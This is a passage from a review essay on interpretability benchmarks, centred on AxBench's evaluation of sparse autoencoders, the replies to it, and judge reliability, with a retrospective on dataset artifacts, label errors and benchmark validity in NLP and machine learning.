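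Wu and colleagues repeated the process for up to 16,000 labels per model to create Concept16K. They used it to train a vector for every label and released the vectors as a replacement for an SAE. Each vector is a direction for GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of its label, whether or not the label correctly described the original latent.

### What a word counter can do

The table shows results averaged over the four places. ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. In the detection column, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present.

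| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The bag-of-words classifier only counts the words in a text and doesn't use Gemma's activations, yet it scores within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text written by language models.

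Their data contain at least one obvious bias. GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to use plain text, wrote the positives. Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, and its sample answers in the paper are full of bulleted lists and bold headings. The classifier splits text at spaces, so it counts the asterisk that marks a bullet as a word.

Only the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, stop a classifier from succeeding on authorship alone. If they made up half of the negatives, a classifier that detected only the author would have an AUROC of 0.75, because it would rank the ordinary negatives perfectly and the hard ones at random. The bag-of-words classifier probably also learned words connected with each concept, which is easy when the writer inserts the concept into every answer, whether or not it belongs there.

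Using the activations raises the score from 0.914 to 0.942, which removes about a third of the wrongly ranked pairs. The advantage grows when the concept is rare, as it would be in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 of difference-in-means fell from 0.918 to 0.711, and that of the bag of words fell from 0.881 to 0.529.

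SAEs had an AUROC of only 0.695 at detection when Wu and colleagues used the latent that each label came from. When they instead used the 144 training examples to find the latent that best separated positives from negatives, the AUROC rose to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap between SAEs and difference-in-means.

The likely reason is that many labels were wrong or incomplete. If a label is wrong, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 texts about the wrong concept. A probe can still learn that concept from the texts, but the latent has to detect something it may never have represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single words and miss abstract concepts, and that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to the labels.

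Still, the 90% estimate of the labels' share is probably too high. An SAE has thousands of latents, and some are bound to respond to bulleted lists. Choosing latents with labelled data lets SAEs benefit from this authorship cue, as the supervised methods already could.

### A score that works like a pass rate

To test steering, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of requests for testing chatbots, and steered the model at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

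$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero.

One concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and one instruction asked for an explanation of natural selection. When prompted to include the concept, Gemma compared natural selection to a master artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge gave the response $C = 1$, $I = 2$ and $F = 2$, so the score was 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. With $C = 0$, the score would have been 0, although the ordinary average of 0, 2 and 2 is 1.33.

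A response with no zeros scores between 1 and 2, so the average score is close to a pass rate. For SAEs, an average of 0.165 means only 8% to 17% of responses avoided a zero. For prompting, the range is 45% to 89%. Whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1 affects the average much more than whether it gives a 1 or a 2.

The SAE latent with the same label led Gemma to answer the same question by writing that natural selection "was a resounding success" and thanking the participants for their positive energy. The latent seems to represent reports of successful events, which is narrower than its label.

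The steering results were less one-sided than the subtitle suggests. SAEs steered better than the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors. Difference-in-means did better than SAEs on only 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half (the paper's text gives 62%, which doesn't match its table). The latents that Wu and colleagues chose with labelled data steered slightly worse than the original ones, so a latent that detects a concept well may be no use for producing it.

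### Choosing latents by their effect

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offered an explanation for this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes, and few do both. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". When they amplified a latent for "hair" in layer 22, the model instead wrote a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

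To find the useful latents, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. They amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This *output score* requires one run of the model and no labelled data.

They then steered the larger Gemma model towards the Concept500 concepts and dropped latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues.

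| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it came before they applied their filter. At layer 31, that earlier rise accounts for three quarters of the gain. The filter alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

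Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions (Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs) or because language-model judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging probably contributes too. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages these means. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five responses and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response ignores the instruction ($C = 2$, $I = 0$, $F = 2$) and another ignores the concept ($C = 0$, $I = 2$, $F = 2$). AxBench scores both 0. Averaging the ratings first gives $C = 1$, $I = 1$ and $F = 2$, for a score of 1.2. Averaging the ratings first can raise a score but never lower it, and the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting in the table don't benefit from it.

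The filter makes the comparison with other methods harder still. It removes concepts whose latents steer badly instead of finding better latents for them, so its average covers only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. In a random sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, and the best AxBench results use a threshold of 0.1. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method. Arad and colleagues report that their layer 20 result reaches 90.7% of the best method's score, but that figure compares it with LoRA. The result is 87% of ReFT-r1's score and 51% of prompting's.

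The paper is good evidence that the output score predicts which latents will steer well, but it doesn't show that SAEs match supervised methods on the same task.

### Relabelling the latents

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the labels in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and looked for a tag that this share predicted well, penalizing false alarms heavily. They excluded tags with too few posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

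On several forums, the relabelled latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original paper. They still did worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's baseline is more reassuring than the one in the earlier reply. They tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's, so their scoring doesn't seem to inflate the results. They also changed AxBench's setup by steering at layers 17 and 32, using 20 instructions per latent, and fixing the latent's activation at a chosen value instead of adding its direction. The last change probably didn't help, since it roughly halved the SAE score in an AxBench ablation, from 0.165 to 0.088. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept.

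The new concepts are also simpler. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than "statements about the nature and condition of entities", and prompting also scored higher with the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with LoRA's old score, but LoRA might well have improved too if they had retrained it on the new concepts.

Their strongest evidence is the concept rating taken alone. SAE steering scored far below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new labels. If simpler concepts fully explained this change, both methods should have improved and the gap might have remained. Better labels don't fully explain it either, because the latents that the pipeline selected steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing good latents.

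The two replies disagree about how to choose latents for steering. Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs a latent responds to have little predictive power for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents mainly by those inputs, and their results were only slightly worse without the output score. This may be because they could be more selective. AxBench required a latent for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could pick the 50 best matches from about 131,000 latents. Perhaps a latent that matches a topic almost perfectly also tends to produce it, while a merely adequate match doesn't. Either way, they have shown that some latents steer well, which is weaker than showing that SAEs have a good latent for any concept a user might choose. They also failed to get good steering from SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, so findings from this dispute, which has relied almost entirely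 on Gemma 2, may not hold for other models.

### How good is the judge?

All of these steering scores depend on a language model's ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wu and colleagues checked the original judge, GPT-4o-mini. Five people each rated 30 steered texts from six methods. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57.

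The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which isn't very well. A correlation of 0.58 means one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. With only 30 texts, the 95% interval for a single rater's correlation would run from about 0.28 to 0.78. Averaging over hundreds of concepts would remove most of the random error but not a consistent bias for or against one method, and 30 texts from six methods are too few to detect such a bias.

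Jørgensen and Hansen found some strange ratings. With the "ornithology" latent, Gemma wrote that Walt Disney "started life as a rather plain, mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge rated the concept as absent and gave a zero. With the "cavalry" latent, Gemma rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, and this also got a zero. A strict reader could defend both ratings, since a bird is not the study of birds. But because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each zero reduced it to zero. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, with no clear sign that either favoured a particular method.

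### Concepts with many values

AxBench has meanwhile become a standard test for new steering methods, and two groups have extended it to cover things its score leaves out.

AxBench does not measure variety, so a vector for "animals" that makes the model mention lions in every answer can get a perfect score. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) added a fourth rating for diversity. It collects the animals that appear across all the steered answers and computes the entropy of the list, which is zero if every answer mentions only lions and highest if many animals appear equally often. It does the same for categories such as mammals and birds. The test covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 families.

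A single direction usually did poorly. The best methods on Gemma-3-1B drew random points from a region around the concept's average activation and moved the model's activation towards them. Much of their advantage came from starting at the right average. Random points scattered around that average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 out of 2, compared with 0.99 for SAEs and 1.59 for the best method.

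Appapogu and colleagues used a setup that put SAEs at a disadvantage. They centred the SAE samples on zero instead of on the concept's average, and they gave the latents random positive and negative weights, although these latents never have negative activations. Even so, SAEs got 0.43 on the original three-part AxBench score, compared with 0.41 for a single difference-in-means vector and 0.24 for ReFT-r1. The researchers had chosen the latents with labelled data and the concepts were plain, so automatic labels did not affect the result. The differences are well within the variation between runs, but SAEs were no longer clearly behind.

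Prompting scored only 0.98 on Gemma-3-1B, which at one billion parameters may be too small to follow such instructions well. Prompting generally beat the other methods on the larger models. One exception was days of the week on Gemma-3-27B, where a curve fitted through the seven days scored 1.93 and prompting scored 1.87.

### Counting the side effects

A steered model may also get worse at tasks that AxBench doesn't test. In October, Yang and colleagues introduced *SteerScope*, which applies 15 measures to 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models. Eleven of the measures cover side effects, including changes in mathematical ability, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

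They kept the Concept500 concepts but had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new training data. The positive and negative examples in each pair now answer the same instruction, and the same model writes both, which removes the authorship cue. The next table shows some results for the smaller model, on English prompts. A-PSR is a recent method that learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. The last column is the share of the gain in the AxBench score that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

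| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's score, so the original finding that prompting steers best no longer holds on that score. But on the larger model, A-PSR's side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range. No steering method produced more of the concept than prompting without also doing more damage overall. To check whether this depended on weighting the 11 side effects equally, Yang and colleagues drew the weights at random. In 99.9% of draws for the larger model, no other method beat prompting on both the amount of the concept produced and overall damage. This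 fell to 92% when they concentrated the weight on a few measures.

The paper's version of the table leaves out methods whose AxBench score rose by less than 0.1, including SAEs. This result doesn't answer either reply, because the main SAE test still used latents associated with the original concepts, and Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method for all concepts, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage if their latents need different strengths.

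### SAEs, labels and scoring

The large gap in AxBench's steering results is between prompting and steering vectors of every kind, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage that better latents may never overcome.

The SAE-specific claim, that a simple difference-in-means vector steers better, rests on a score of 0.239 for the vector against 0.165 for SAEs. Changing the judge, the instructions and the order of averaging moved the SAE score by more than this difference, even before any latents were selected. Because Neuronpedia's labels are also doubtful, the original result can't establish that SAE directions are worse for steering.

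Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the choice of latent. The small deficit that remains agrees with the probing results on 113 datasets, where SAEs brought no improvement even though the latents were chosen without automatic labels.

Whether label errors should count against SAEs depends on the user. Someone who looks up "ornithology" on Neuronpedia and steers with the latent is affected by any mistake in the label, and AxBench gives a fair idea of how well the steering will work. Labelled examples can help to find a better latent, but a person who has them can also quickly compute a difference-in-means vector without an SAE. Better labels would help most where nobody has examples yet, which is the situation SAEs were meant for. For a researcher who wants to know whether SAEs have found the directions a model uses, label errors only add noise to the results.

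None of these papers includes the experiment needed to separate the three causes. For each of the 500 concepts, researchers would use the training examples to find the latent that steers best towards it, and keep every concept in the average even if no latent works. They would then score SAEs, difference-in-means and prompting with the same judge and instructions, computing the harmonic mean for each response. Repeating this with the Neuronpedia latents would show how much relying on the labels lowers the SAE scores. Rescoring the same responses by averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean would show how much the results depend on the order of those steps.

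## Retrospective studies of shared datasets in NLP and machine learning

Arguments like the one over AxBench are new to interpretability, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and computer vision had them years ago. They had trained and ranked models on the same few datasets for so long that several groups went back to check the data. Although the models in those studies are now obsolete, the studies are still a useful record of what happens to a dataset when thousands of people use it.

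### Half of the question

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The two largest datasets were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For both, paid workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses are that there are at least three people on the dock (entailment), that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral) and that she is not taking money for any of the sticks (contradiction).

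In a natural language inference dataset, the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52–54% of the time on MultiNLI, compared with 34–35% for always choosing the most common label.

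The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, they often added "no" or "nobody". For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one, they added a purpose or a reason. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. SNLI's guidelines used a sentence about animals outdoors as an example of entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs.

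Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models was 93.4% accurate on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% accurate on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues and owe most of their success to the easy items. The models probably did use the clues, since the error rate was four times as high on hard items. But easy items make up two thirds of the test, so their share of the correct answers, about 72%, is only slightly larger than their share of the test. A model that used only the same clues would have scored zero on the hard items, so the full models must also have used the premise.

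Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only classifier beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label on six of them. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

On the other four datasets the classifier did no better than the baseline, but they may still contain clues. They are the four smallest of the ten, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn from. One of them is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as negation strongly predicted its labels. Many concept datasets are smaller still, so a text-only classifier's failure on them is only weak evidence that they are free of clues.

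### Removing the shortcut

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect a clue that lies in the relationship between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage this rule, because among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 fit the rule and 261 contradict it.

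"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether models assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. It introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 new sentence pairs generated from templates, covering this assumption and two narrower versions of it. The assumption gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was right about 84% of the time on MultiNLI itself, but it was never right on the HANS pairs that swapped the subject and object.

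The difficulty of the sentences can't explain such a lopsided result. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Mechanical Turk workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of answer.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with another 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, which increased the training data by about 8%. Most of the models did very well. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, probably because the added data still included many passive sentences that don't. Devbunova's crossed probe may have failed on harmful requests for a similar reason.

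Deleting examples that contain a telltale word can also create a new clue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such clues across labels instead. Filtering a concept dataset written by a language model, as many researchers now do, could cause the same problem.

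### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for plain labeling mistakes in ten standard image, text and audio datasets. They used a classifier's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they showed workers only a sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

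By this rule, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was 5.8% for ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark of the 2010s, but that figure is probably too low. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the classifier hadn't flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, usually because a second label also applied. Including these would bring the total close to 20%.

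Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking changed drastically when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on images for which the workers had agreed on a label different from the original. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

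Some of this reversal is arithmetic, because a model gives one answer per image and each match with a wrong label rules out a match with the right one. The way the researchers found the errors may also have favoured some models. They used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels and suggest alternatives, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. According to the paper, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled images became "just 6%" more common, but this means an increase from about 3% of the test set to 9%.

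Larger models did reproduce the wrong labels more often, presumably because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes from the training data, much as logistic regression learned to reproduce CoLA's disputed judgements. A model that trails another by a small margin may therefore just be worse at imitating the labellers' mistakes. The same applies to a probe trained and tested on labels from GPT-4o.

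### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark with correct labels can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity*, a term from the social sciences, is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the construct validity of four benchmarks of stereotyping in language systems. The benchmarks use pairs of sentences, one of which is supposed to express or fit a stereotype. The score depends on which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, or on how much better it performs on the stereotypical sentences.

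The title comes from a StereoSet test labelled as being about race. The test begins with a person who likes "Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original). The model then chooses between an exchange student who starred in art shows and plays and one who starred in the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and here it describes a fish. Neither sentence about the student is related to Norwegians or salmon.

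Four of the researchers compiled a list of such flaws and checked random samples of 100 tests from each dataset (all 120 for Winogender).

| Benchmark | Tests with no flaw | Tests with no flaw beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, answer depends on knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, answer depends on syntax | 38% | 48% |
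| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The last column excludes problems such as typing errors and mismatched sentence lengths, but the figures barely improve. The standard is strict, because a single flaw fails a test that may still carry some information. Even so, it is hard to see how to interpret an average over StereoSet when at least nine tenths of its items have a problem more serious than spelling errors.

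Some of these flaws apply directly to the matched pairs that interpretability researchers use to compute concept vectors. One CrowS-Pairs test compares "Vince was poor" with "Vince was rich", each followed by "so he had very little money". The edit changes one word but makes the sentence contradictory. In another pair, a construction worker's wheelbarrow gets stuck in gravel, and the edit replaces "wheelbarrow" with "wheelchair", a much less likely word in that context. A difference-in-means vector from pairs like these would combine the intended concept with plausibility.

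Blodgett and colleagues distinguish between an unclear idea of what to measure and a poor way of measuring it. They would accept any consistent definition of stereotyping, but often couldn't find one. Deception research has a similar problem because its datasets don't share a definition of deception.

### Few datasets, many possible winners

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far machine learning depends on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue maintained largely by volunteers, to trace which datasets papers on 133 kinds of task had used. For each task they computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

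$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as for four datasets used seven, one, one and one times.

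The concentration of dataset use rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020 for a task of fixed size and age, though it rose more slowly in NLP. In one part of the study, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. Papers also often used datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median computer-vision task, compared with 27.4% in NLP. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their models on a dataset made for that purpose.

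Koch and colleagues do not treat all of this as a fault. Researchers need to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good, and some data are too expensive or private for most groups to collect. But a flaw in a popular dataset can affect a whole field, and withdrawing the dataset may not stop that. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that was withdrawn in June 2019 after a report in the *Financial Times*. The following year, people could still download copies, and researchers were still publishing results from it.

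Combining several datasets into one benchmark makes each less important, but someone has to choose which ones to combine. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used the scores of about 55 language models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks to rank the models on every possible subset of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 sets gave a different top three.

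On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for processing long inputs, the overall winner among 11 models did not come first on any of the five tasks listed in the paper. On VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, the average rank correlation between a single task and the overall score was about 0.6, and the correlation was negative for a few tasks. A benchmark's average can therefore favour a model that is decent at everything over one that would suit a particular user better.

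The SuperGLUE result is less alarming than it first seems. Many of the 55 models were variants of the same design, so some differences between them were probably small. If only six can rank first, whichever four tasks are chosen, the benchmark has at least ruled out the other 49. The paper also doesn't separate real differences between tasks from random variation between training runs, which accounted for much of the instability Chanin found in SAEBench.

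Findings about datasets can also change as people pass them on. Dehghani and colleagues report that correcting labels changes the ranking of models, but Northcutt and colleagues found this only on subsets rich in errors. Dehghani and colleagues also mistakenly write that SNLI's labels can be predicted from the premise alone, rather than from the hypothesis alone.

### A rebuilt ImageNet

None of these studies measures adaptive overfitting, which can be severe in theory. By 2019, researchers had been competing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images.

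Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to find out how much harm this had done. They went back to the original sources of the photographs, followed the original instructions for labelling and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Then they ran a decade's worth of published models on both the old and the new images. Let $A_S$ be a model's accuracy on the old test set, $A_D$ its accuracy on the whole population from which that set came, and $A_{S'}$ and $A_{D'}$ the same for the new one. The drop has three parts:

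$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error is only about one point, so it can't be the main cause. To separate the other two parts of the drop, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer ones reflected more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall further. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

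This was good news, but the figure of 1.7 is partly a ceiling effect. A model that is already 98% accurate can't gain much on the old images, but it still has room to improve on harder ones. Recht and colleagues also plot accuracies on a scale that corrects for this, using $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. On that scale, the drop for five of their CIFAR-10 models comes out nearly constant:

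| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in $\Phi^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The newer models weren't fundamentally more robust than the old ones, but they hadn't overfitted more either. For the eight ImageNet models in the paper's main table, the drop is about 0.32 for the two oldest methods and 0.34 to 0.36 for the rest. Either mild overfitting or a slight difference in the mix of easy and hard images could explain this pattern.

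A constant drop could also come from overfitting that affects every model equally. Recht and colleagues say they can't exclude this, but they offer a better explanation, which is how the photographs were selected. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. This small choice in data collection therefore had a larger effect on scores than a decade of overfitting seems to have had.

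Blum and Hardt also found little adaptive overfitting in their photo-quality contest, and Dehghani and colleagues cite work on MNIST and on Kaggle competitions that found the same. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that this is partly because a test set with many classes is harder to overfit.

### Reforms and what came of them

In 2021 Samuel Bowman, one of SNLI's creators, and George Dahl set out four requirements for language benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Good performance on a benchmark should imply that a model has the ability it tests, the labels should be reliable, the test should be large enough to detect the differences people care about, and the benchmark should discourage harmful social bias.

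Bowman and Dahl doubted a popular alternative, in which people write test items to fool an existing model. They objected that such items guarantee low scores for current models without making it any clearer what the scores measure. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had used this method, in three rounds, to make NLI harder. It did so, since a RoBERTa model trained only on these data scored just 43% in the second and third rounds. But a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 42%, so those rounds barely tested whether the model could relate two sentences.

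The same year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticized treating ImageNet or GLUE (SuperGLUE's predecessor) as a measure of general ability. They argued that no fixed collection of tasks can represent everything, so a benchmark should cover a specific task that its makers can describe. They wanted researchers to supplement scores with audits and error analysis.

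These ideas seem to have spread slowly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how benchmarks for large language models handle construct validity. It still found "a pressing need for shared standards and best practices" and offered its own checklist, four years after two prominent papers had called for much the same thing.

Chatbot Arena, the most popular ranking of chatbots, has no fixed test set to overfit, because users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of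 comparisons. The researchers also submitted private variants of their own and confirmed that choosing the best score helps even when the models are nearly identical.

Hiding a concept dataset behind a host may not protect it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that developers can still fit their models to the format and topics popular on such a site. Even the Ladder and Thresholdout work only if the host applies the same rules to everyone.

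### How far the comparison holds

The findings about shortcuts apply almost unchanged to interpretability datasets. Garg used classifiers to test truth datasets for shortcuts, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI, and got similar results. The problem may be worse in interpretability. Thousands of people wrote SNLI, and even the most telling words appeared in only a small share of the hypotheses. If one language model writes every example from one prompt, the patterns in its text are probably more uniform and so easier for a probe to use.

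The reassuring result about ImageNet carries over much less well to concept datasets. ImageNet's old test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, while many concept datasets have a few hundred test examples and two classes. For methods that are about 80% accurate, the sampling error on 300 examples is 13 times as large as on 50,000. The ImageNet models also ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, so their ranking was easy to preserve, whereas rival probes and SAEs often differ by a percentage point or two.

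However, no concept dataset has had nearly as much use as a benchmark gets in ten years of constant competition. Methods could overfit to AxBench's test items, but the cues in its training texts were there from the start.

Rebuilding a test set can't reveal such cues. If researchers recreated SNLI with the same instructions, workers would presumably use words like "animal" and "outdoors" again, and models that relied on those words would keep their places in the ranking. Likewise, a ranking of deception probes could stay the same on a rebuilt dataset but reflect how well the probes detect some confound.

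NLP researchers could usually settle doubts about a dataset by asking people. Linguists can judge whether one sentence implies another, and five workers can say what a photograph shows. Interpretability researchers can also ask people whether Baghdad is in China, but nobody can confirm that a direction in activation space represents truth by looking at it. Steering a model with the direction gives some independent evidence, which NLI researchers didn't have, but successful steering doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

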